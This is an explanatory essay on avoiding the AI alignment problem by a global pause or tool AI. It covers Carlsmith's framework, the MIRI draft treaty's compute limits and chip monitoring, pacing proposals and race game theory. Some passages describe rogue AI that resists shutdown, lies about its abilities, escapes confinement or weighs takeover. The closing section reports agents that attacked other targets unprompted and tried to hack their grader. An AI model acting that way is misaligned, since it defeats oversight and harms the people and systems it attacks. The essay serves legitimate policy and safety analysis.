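# Avoiding the AI alignment problem by not building superintelligent agents: a global pause and tool AI

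## What it means to avoid the alignment problem

The AI alignment problem is how to get useful work from AI systems far more capable than people without losing control of them. Most research on it is about how to make such systems safe, on the assumption that somebody will build them. Another option is not to build them, and proposals for this take two main forms. A global pause would stop AI development above a set level of danger in every country that matters, for a fixed or indefinite period. A restriction to "tool AI" would let development go on, but mainly of AI that answers questions, makes predictions or produces designs for people, who then decide and act themselves.

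In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith places such proposals among the other ways of dealing with the problem. His terms distinguish whether anyone builds the dangerous kind of AI from whether humanity gets the benefits people want it for, two questions that people tend to merge. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most advanced AI, but he writes in a personal capacity.

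### Superintelligent agents and why they might seek power

A superintelligent AI, in Carlsmith's sense, is far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task where such superiority is possible (it isn't in noughts and crosses, for example). An AI that only just meets this threshold counts, however much further AI could go. Carlsmith argues that large organisations don't already meet it, using an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2000, it would probably have done little better than its best single player. Organisations are also slow and badly coordinated compared with a program that thinks faster than a brain and that its owner can copy cheaply. Since September 2026, an executive order has had US federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella explained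 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the order defines the new term by the existing statutory definition of AI. A federal document about Super Intelligence may therefore concern software that isn't superintelligent in Carlsmith's sense, such as a spam filter.

An agent uses a sophisticated picture of the world to make and carry out coherent plans, at least partly in pursuit of fairly long-term goals. A superintelligent AI agent must fit this description and also be superintelligent. A program that predicts chemical reactions better than any chemist but pursues no goals is not an agent. An assistant that spends a week following up on unpaid invoices is an agent of a sort, but it is far from superintelligent.

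Superintelligent agents may seek power even if nobody gives them a wish to rule. Money, computing power, freedom from interference and continued operation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may all have reasons to secure them. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the idea in a six-premise argument that building such agents will end in catastrophe, then assessed each premise.

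Carlsmith later thought that some of his earlier work had left instrumental convergence too vague. In the second essay of his newer series, he listed what has to be true of an AI before it seeks power in the way people fear. The AI has to choose among plans and carry out its chosen plan coherently enough to finish it. It has to understand the world well enough to see seizing power as an option. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Finally, the AI has to judge that seeking power is better, all things considered, than behaving well.

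Carlsmith explains this last requirement with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She gives herself even odds of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to flee abroad and live under another name. Her choice depends on how much she wants the money on those terms (ambition), how much she minds the lying and stealing on the way (inhibition), how much she dreads failing (failure aversion), and how content she is with her job as it stands (satisfaction). Carlsmith gives no formula, but the comparison is easy to write down. If *p* is the chance of success, going rogue pays when

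*p* × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − *p*) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

The left side is far too small for most employees, but it might not be for a superintelligent agent. As *p* nears 1, fear of failure stops deterring the AI. Inhibition shrinks too, because an AI with many routes to power can pick one that its scruples allow. That leaves ambition to be weighed against satisfaction, and the AI only has to value having taken over slightly more than carrying on as before. Much of the classic writing on the subject assumed an AI in roughly this position, so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent agent could get there, but he also thinks people may well be able to prevent it, and he considers the argument much less clear if they do.

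In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argued that the leading theorems meant to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power face five challenges. If he is right, the informal argument may still hold, but without mathematical support. The case for not building superintelligent agents therefore rests on disaster being a serious possibility, since nobody has proved that it is the default.

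The disaster to be avoided is loss of control. In Carlsmith's terms, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities, or escaping the environment its operators confined it to. Loss of control occurs when AIs go rogue on such a scale, and attempts to correct them fail so badly, that they become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

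No single AI has to plan this. Many AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, keep competing and trading with one another, and still end up with all the power, much as humans came to dominate the other species without any one group organising it. It also doesn't matter how much power the AIs start with. One might break out of a laboratory that was only testing it, while others might already be running companies, courts and armies when they stop obeying. But the term excludes power that people hand over freely and that AIs hold without ever going rogue, as well as harm that a human intends. If an AI general seizes a neighbour's territory because a dictator wants it to, that is conquest rather than loss of control. The general goes rogue if it then refuses to give the army back.

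### Safety, benefits and the ways not to fail

Carlsmith measures outcomes against two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means only avoiding loss of control over AI, so it does not cover other dangers, such as an AI that helps a terrorist make a weapon. Benefits means having access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which people usually take to include cures for disease, an end to poverty and much faster science. Access is enough, so people who could use superintelligence to cure cancer but choose not to have still achieved Benefits, as has a totalitarian regime that controls the AI and uses it badly. The alignment problem arises because pursuing Benefits can put Safety at risk.

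A civilisation that loses control has failed. Short of that, Carlsmith distinguishes three ways not to fail:

| | Superintelligent AI agents | Access to the main benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding | Nobody builds them | Possible, by other routes |
| Handling | Somebody builds them, but can safely use them only for some tasks or under tight restrictions | Possible, if other minds do the rest of the work |
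| Solving | Somebody builds them and can safely draw on their main abilities | Yes |

Handling the problem might mean, for example, letting such agents do only mathematics. Carlsmith calls an outcome with both Safety and Benefits a "victory" and one with Safety alone a "costly non-failure". Solving the problem always brings victory, while avoiding or handling it can lead to either outcome. He prefers victory but thinks people should accept costly non-failure if they have to.

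Avoiding the problem does not by definition mean giving up the benefits. Carlsmith lists several substitutes for superintelligent agents: non-agentic AI, agents with narrow or uneven abilities, agents that are only somewhat better than people but very fast, and agents that care only about the short term. He also includes people whose minds are enhanced through biology, brain-computer links, or whole brain emulation in software. These routes may be slower or more expensive, so his definition requires only the *main* benefits. How much slower depends on the task. If slow experiments are holding up a cure for cancer, a superintelligence may not find one much sooner than a fast AI slightly above human level, though it might find ways to learn more from fewer experiments.

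The world is avoiding the problem today only because nobody has yet built a superintelligent agent. It is also going without the benefits of superintelligence, so by Carlsmith's definitions the present is a costly non-failure, though no one chose it. People are trying hard to build such agents, and Carlsmith wrote in the introduction to his series that he expects them to succeed, maybe very soon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. On that basis, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) gathered reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the starkest from the alignment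 researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and calls for a pause. Many others remain sceptical. If such forecasts are even roughly right, the world will keep avoiding the problem beyond the next few years only if people decide to.

### Help with the transition

The benefits that matter most to Carlsmith are what he calls transition benefits, the ways a safe superintelligence could help with the arrival of advanced AI itself, as distinct from benefits such as curing cancer. It could design the next generation of AI to be safe, or report that it cannot. It could also help contain less careful developers, improve coordination between rivals, and advise on what to do next when the decision involves hard ethical questions.

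Giving up these benefits, unlike giving up a medical advance, also sacrifices some later safety. A society that has stopped short of superintelligence still faces the possibility that somebody will build it, and has to work on alignment and watch for incautious developers with weaker help than superintelligent agents could provide. Carlsmith therefore asks whether any strategy that secures Safety without Benefits can last.

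Solving the alignment problem, in his sense, means gaining safe access to a superintelligent agent's main abilities before any loss of control has happened. He concedes that this doesn't guarantee safety afterwards either, even for the first few decades. One developer could have a perfectly obedient superintelligence while a rogue AI from elsewhere is already loose, or while less careful rivals hold most of the power. That avoidance may not last is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears. The better objection is that whoever avoids the problem must face the same dangers without a superintelligent agent's help.

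It is uncertain how much weaker the remaining help would be. Carlsmith sees a case for aiming first at AIs that fall short of superintelligence, perhaps close to human level or much better at some tasks than others, but could still radically improve the safety situation. His main example is the automated alignment researcher, an AI that does the work of today's AI safety researchers. If such AIs can supply most of the transition benefits, avoiding the alignment problem gives up few of them. These AIs would themselves have to be safe, and some would be agents, though not superintelligent ones.

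### Limiting how far AI goes, or what kind people build

Deliberately avoiding the alignment problem requires what Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, calls capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. In his simple model, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range, developers use risk evaluation to judge where their frontier is relative to it, and capability restraint keeps them from exceeding it. This is harder with several developers, because some may be less careful than others, and each has reason to take more risk if it fears that another will get ahead.

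A global pause halts frontier AI development at some level, and in its simplest form it does not distinguish between kinds of AI beyond that level. Tool AI depends on that distinction. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, warns against picturing AI as a single line of capability that ends in superintelligent agents, because systems also differ in kind, and restraint can steer developers towards some kinds and away from others. For example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes giving up AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. His *Keep The Future Human* would still allow quite general and powerful tools, provided that people are guaranteed meaningful control over them.

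A pause and tool AI prevent different conditions for power-seeking from being met. A pause keeps AI too weak for a takeover attempt to have much chance of success, so *p* stays low whatever the AI's goals are. A tool in the strict sense makes no long-range plans of its own, so it never weighs attempting a takeover against not attempting one.

A government could combine a pause with tool AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, favours a long-term worldwide moratorium on all dangerous AI activities, but would still allow narrow AI to help with biological and medical problems, according to the *Summary* of its position. Carlsmith's "waystations", milestones from which the rest of the path should be easier, include a global pause and a moratorium on autonomous general agents that exempts more tool-like AI. He regards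 neither as permanent, whereas others want superintelligence prohibited for decades or for good.

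## How a global pause would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a global pause, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. All four authors work at MIRI. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence while people keep using existing AI. The halt would have to cover every country. They think that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only the US and China stopped, someone else probably would within a couple of years. They offer their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise, and they concede that the political will to sign such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

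### What the treaty would forbid

The draft's basic rule bans building superintelligence, defined as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't wait to see whether a model meets that definition, and nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build one that does. The working rules therefore limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Any unauthorised training run over the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

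The treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. For a run between these limits, the developer must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the computation in advance, and it may use only techniques from an approved list. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical staff can halt the run.

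By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them for anyone to download. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep running existing models but limits each further training run on them to 10²³ FLOP.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers would have to train smaller models than they already have. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They also want a safety margin because methods keep improving, so the same amount of computation produces more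 capable models over time.

### Why the treaty controls chips

A limit on training works only if someone can tell how much training is happening. Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but AI chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, mostly on a production process that only two or three plants are likely to support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print these processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily and that a country would struggle to copy it in secret. But China's own supply chain is growing, and MIRI warns that controlling chips becomes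 much less promising if chipmaking spreads before governments act.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that the treaty uses as its unit of computing power, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. A site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city, and satellites can detect its transmission lines, substations and waste heat. A government might disguise a data centre as another plant that uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every smelter. They think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and they expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records would help find small clusters but would miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between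 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s have already reached China.

### The chip register, with an example

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work, though some would have to move small clusters into larger centres and connect remotely. Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters and file a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

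Inspectors would track new chips from fabrication to installation, and a factory they couldn't track would have to stop making them. Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines for making them, which would give those countries a reason to join.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 H100s, which it has to declare whatever it uses them for. If they run at half their theoretical peak, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, they perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second. The table compares three training runs on this cluster with the same runs on 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without declaring them.

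| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | No permission needed | 17 minutes | 18 hours |
| 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Legal with approval and monitoring | 6 days | 1 year |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (about the size of DeepSeek-V3) | Banned | 5 weeks | 6 years |

The training limits apply on any hardware, so a year-long run on 16 chips is illegal without approval, although inspectors might well miss it. But even the smallest banned run, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would take 16 chips two years, which makes cheating with so few chips impractical. Somebody could try to link many small clusters instead, so the treaty counts chips as one cluster if fast connections join them or if they work on the same job.

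The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, and an appendix to the draft has a slower timetable. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The dates roughly match how long the smallest cluster in each group would need for a banned run: 1.2 days for 10,000 chips, 12 days for 1,000, and 117 days for 100. But larger clusters in a group could finish a banned run before their deadline. A site with 9,000 H100s would need only 1.3 days, and it would not have to be registered until day 10. The timetable depends on governments knowing where all clusters above 1,000 H100s are before the treaty takes effect, which Scher and colleagues expect.

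### Limits on research

Counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. If researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation, inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well, while acknowledging that this is controversial and normally a bad idea.

The restrictions cover research into methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, and methods for training it outside monitored facilities. They also cover research into better ways of making AI chips and more efficient chip designs, because a data centre with efficient chips uses less power and is easier to hide. Governments would ban some of this research and supervise the rest. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling,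 would remain legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

Research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre, so most of the checks are on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Governments could also offer them other work, as the International Science and Technology Center has done for former Soviet nuclear scientists since 1994 to stop their expertise from spreading. A few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers might still escape notice. How long a pause could hold depends heavily on how much such a group could achieve.

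### Who checks, and what they can verify now

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the US and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, and a technical body under it would do the routine monitoring. Because AI can change faster than diplomats can meet, the head of the technical body could tighten the training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days. The US and China would also run their own checks, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both countries. Whistleblowers could get asylum for themselves and their families.

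Any member could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval would require consensus, so the US or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies, satellites and informants, and decide how strongly the veto suggested a violation.

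Much of the equipment for monitoring declared sites already exists. Inspectors can count chips, measure power use and network traffic, install cameras, and confirm that machines are switched off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It is harder to tell what a running chip is doing. The treaty allows inference, which means running a finished model, but not large-scale training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could allow only slow cables, which would prevent the chips from training large models but still let them serve users. Inspectors could also rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to check that the declarations were true.

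Inspectors still lack a chip that can reliably report its own use from a distance. Current chips probably have security flaws that an owner could exploit, and an owner can decline the software updates that would add location tracking. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) estimates that developing hardware able to withstand a government cheating in secret would take two to five years. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate but count from late 2025, because they knew of no significant progress by then. They hope that adding the technology to existing chips would take only another year or two. Until the technology is ready, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

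AI companies' own records could be useful sooner. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run and let independent auditors check the logs. They argue that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%.

The draft's largest gap is that it doesn't work out how governments would control what people use AI models for. It concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could substantially automate that research, governments would also have to control their use, which would take more invasive monitoring and might be impossible. If METR is right about how much AI already speeds up progress at Anthropic, a pause that began now would probably need those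 controls from the start.

### What would happen to violators

A country under suspicion would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Under the draft, force is a last resort. A country that used it would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and could not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree in advance not to retaliate. But no country would need the council's permission to strike, because the council would review such actions only afterwards.

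The same threat applies to countries that never joined or that leave. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions, and the proposal doesn't assume that legal barriers would hold. It mentions stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, but leaves them out of the draft text.

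Arms control treaties usually leave threats of force implicit. Scher and colleagues make the threat explicit in their treaty because they think deterrence works better when every government knows what will follow a violation. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the US and China, the two countries most able to break an AI treaty, both have them. Carlsmith also thinks an agreement may need the threat of attack as a backstop, and suggests building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them. But he warns that the more a pause depends on force, the greater the risk of a war between great powers.

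### What would stay legal, and how the pause would end

People could keep using the AI services that existed when the treaty took effect. The technical body could exempt safe activities, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and allow them to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under its supervision. Factories could keep making AI chips, though the council might limit yearly production so that no country could stockpile enough for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence.

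The treaty has no end date and no test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions: a field of alignment research with years of success, agreement among experts that its methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. They expect meeting such conditions could take decades.

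Carlsmith distinguishes red-lighting (forbidding dangerous development) from green-lighting (approving the next step once developers have shown it to be safe enough). The MIRI draft is almost entirely red-lighting. Its inspectors can approve medium-sized runs and narrow applications, but it has no procedure for approving a general model more capable than today's. Carlsmith thinks a plan should include such a procedure, partly because governments are less likely to adopt a pause that offers no way to resume development, although he expects rival states to find green-lighting hard to arrange. He accepts that a plain ban could be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

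### An off switch for later use

Governments that aren't ready for a halt could prepare for one by building what MIRI calls an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects everywhere. Countries could build it without agreeing that a halt is necessary, since few people would object to having the option. They might then use it after a "warning shot", an AI disaster serious enough to convince them that something worse was coming. A short pause, in one country or several, could give them time to arrange a long one. MIRI adds that a warning shot may never come, which is a reason to consider using the switch without one.

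An off switch is easier to agree on than a halt, but governments would still have to decide when to use it. The MIRI treaty proposal argues against waiting, because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one, and once that model exists, a ban on training is no longer enough. Building the switch could also take years, during which AI would keep improving.

### Slowing down without stopping

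A single company can hold back without any agreement. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" when a developer ahead of its rivals spends the time it has gained on safety, and "dropping out of the race" when a developer slows down even though others will overtake it. Neither stops other developers, so most proposals for slowing AI down involve some kind of collective rule.

Since the summer of 2026, much of the debate has been about "pacing", which *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) defines as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to do this internationally, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace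 the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Pacing also appeals to some people who dislike a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht says he thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it from a worse position, whereas pacing lets a society choose its speed. But he adds that no one yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

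One option is to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Dean and Larsen would use their audited logs to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. In their illustration, this share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company's chips don't sit idle. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They consider this too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to set up a more durable regime, possibly the MIRI treaty.

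Amodei prefers a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that a company that develops a significantly more capable model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent a chain in which each AI builds its successor without people understanding what is happening. Training could continue during the wait, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the rule to delay the most dangerous capabilities by months rather than years. Waiting periods need the same audits as caps. Lifland argues that without audits, almost any form of pacing short of switching the chips off would fail, since a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

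Unlike caps and waiting periods, step-by-step approval requires an assessment of whether each new system is safe. Before each major advance, a developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next system won't cause a catastrophe, and could proceed only if an independent regulator accepted it. Carlsmith favours a regime of this general kind, in which the same controls apply again at each new level of capability and no single pause has to solve the problem permanently. He thinks it could work within one country much as aircraft approval does, with the regulator judging designs that it doesn't build or own.

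Step-by-step approval would allow progress wherever it was safe, but only if regulators could tell which steps were safe. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he expects their decisions to be disputed judgement calls because so little is known about how to assess the risks. For now he would rather cap research compute, because auditors can measure it.

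## Whether companies and states would stop

A pause requires AI developers and their governments to go slower than they could. Many people think they won't, because whoever holds back lets someone else take the lead. They often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. On this view, each developer rushes whether or not its rival does, because it expects its own AI to be safer than the rival's and wants to be the winner if humanity survives. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes a well-known version of this argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement on superintelligence looked extremely unstable because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

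Carlsmith agrees that a credible agreement would be very valuable, but he thinks that treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma may make it look harder than it is. Following the AI researcher Katja Grace, he suggests that the race could be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go for the stag if he expects help and for a rabbit if he doesn't. It is therefore stable for both to hunt the stag or for both to hunt rabbits, and which happens depends largely on what each hunter expects of the other.

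### When waiting is the best reply to waiting

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, starts from an ordinary arms race. A country loses 1 unit by building weapons, and if it builds alone, it takes 10 units from its rival. Building is therefore better whatever the rival does. She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, which is worse than the 0 a country gets if neither builds. But if the rival builds, building yields −6 and not building yields −10, so each country should do whatever the other does, as in a stag hunt.

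With these payoffs, the arms race returns if the chance of disaster falls below 45%. If the chance is above 90%, a country should never build, even if its rival does. Grace stresses that she made the payoffs up, and that human extinction is obviously worse than ten times the cost of a research programme. She argues that knowing there are two rivals isn't enough to tell which game they are playing.

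Carlsmith's example has more realistic stakes. A country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't assign values to the worlds where humanity survives. To finish the calculation, we can value extinction at 0, a world led by the country at 1, a world led by its rival at *r*, and the shared world that follows if both wait at *s*. We also assume that if both rush, each is equally likely to be first.

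If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.9 × *s* and rushing is worth 0.5 × 1. Waiting is better when

*s* > 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56.

If the rival rushes, waiting is worth 0.4 × *r*. Rushing gives an even chance of being first, so it is worth ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 × *r*, or 0.25 + 0.2 × *r*. Rushing is better when

*r* < 1.25,

which always holds for a country that prefers its own leadership to its rival's. The table shows the results if the rival's world is worth 0.4 and the shared world is halfway between the two, at 0.7.

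| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If the rival values the outcomes in the same way, both countries do best by waiting together, and neither gains by breaking away. But they can also get stuck in a race that gives each of them about half as much. With these values, a country does better by waiting only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will wait too. This is why Carlsmith worries about self-fulfilling prophecies. If each side announces that the other will obviously defect, both may race for that reason alone. In a stag hunt like this, inspections mainly have to convince each side that the other is waiting, rather than hold back countries that would gain by cheating.

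The result depends on how much a country values the shared world. If it values that world at only 0.5, waiting together is worth 0.45, less than the 0.50 it gets by rushing alone, so the situation is again a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which two rushed projects are so much more dangerous than one that a country should wait even while its rival rushes. In the table's example, this would require an extinction risk above 77% when both rush.

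### Players who don't believe in the risk

The example so far assumes that both countries believe rushing could kill everyone. Suppose instead that the rival puts that risk at zero but otherwise has the same preferences. Rushing alone is then worth 1 to it, against 0.7 for waiting together. If the other country rushes, joining the race is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.4, so the rival rushes either way. It also has no reason to sign a treaty, because a race is worth as much to it as a joint wait, and waiting would delay the benefits of AI.

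The country that takes the risk seriously then has to choose between 0.16 and 0.33, so it rushes too. It ends up in a race that it thinks has a 55% chance of killing everyone, because one player disagreed about the danger. Carlsmith points out that this game is worse than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because one player wouldn't want a general slowdown even if everyone could rely on it.

A rival may rush even if it accepts that doing so carries some risk. If it still puts the danger of waiting at 10%, it will rush against a waiting opponent whenever it thinks the risk of rushing is below 37%. Several leaders of AI companies have given lower figures. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

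The post argues that a stag hunt is still possible at these levels, because extinction may be much worse than winning is good. In its model, waiting is safe and leaves things as they are. If *p* is the chance of doom, rushing against a waiting rival pays only when

*p* < gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from doom).

If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold for stopping is a 10% risk. The threshold reaches 50% only if the loss and the gain are equal. A leader who puts the risk at 10% would stop only if they think the present world has at least nine-tenths of the value of the world after winning, with extinction counted as zero. A president with a country to lose may well think this, but it is less clear that a company founder who expects AI to end disease and poverty would.

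Companies and states can race to build AI even when it isn't in their interest, so their behaviour doesn't settle whether it is. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. If they are making this kind of mistake, good evidence about the danger could do more than a treaty. Grace noted in her earlier essay that hardly anyone eats sand, even without an agreement not to, because nobody would gain by it.

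She also listed valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, genetic changes to human embryos and some medical research. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, though as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed not to. These cases count against the idea that nobody can resist a profitable technology. But few of these technologies had the backing of companies worth over a trillion dollars, or of governments that expected to lose a strategic contest by waiting.

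### What the companies have said since 2023

The first prominent call for a pause came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies paused. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thinks studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

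Anthropic's public position had changed by June 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), the company said that a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, notably the US and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. Despite the headline, this statement sets a condition for a joint pause and doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping first.

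The employees' open letter asking for pacing tools, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed in July. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. They address their request to the US government and say that competitive pressure will keep any company or country from slowing down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that he had signed partly because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Players in a stag hunt need this kind of knowledge, because each has to know that the others are willing to cooperate and that the others know it too.

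These statements don't show that a company would stop if its rivals did. People caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for rules that bind everyone, because they too prefer joint restraint to a race. The two games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had really stopped, which nobody has had the chance to observe. The letters are better evidence that many people inside the companies take the danger seriously, though signing one requires little sacrifice. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake in moving quickly. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

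Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for going further than the July letter. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

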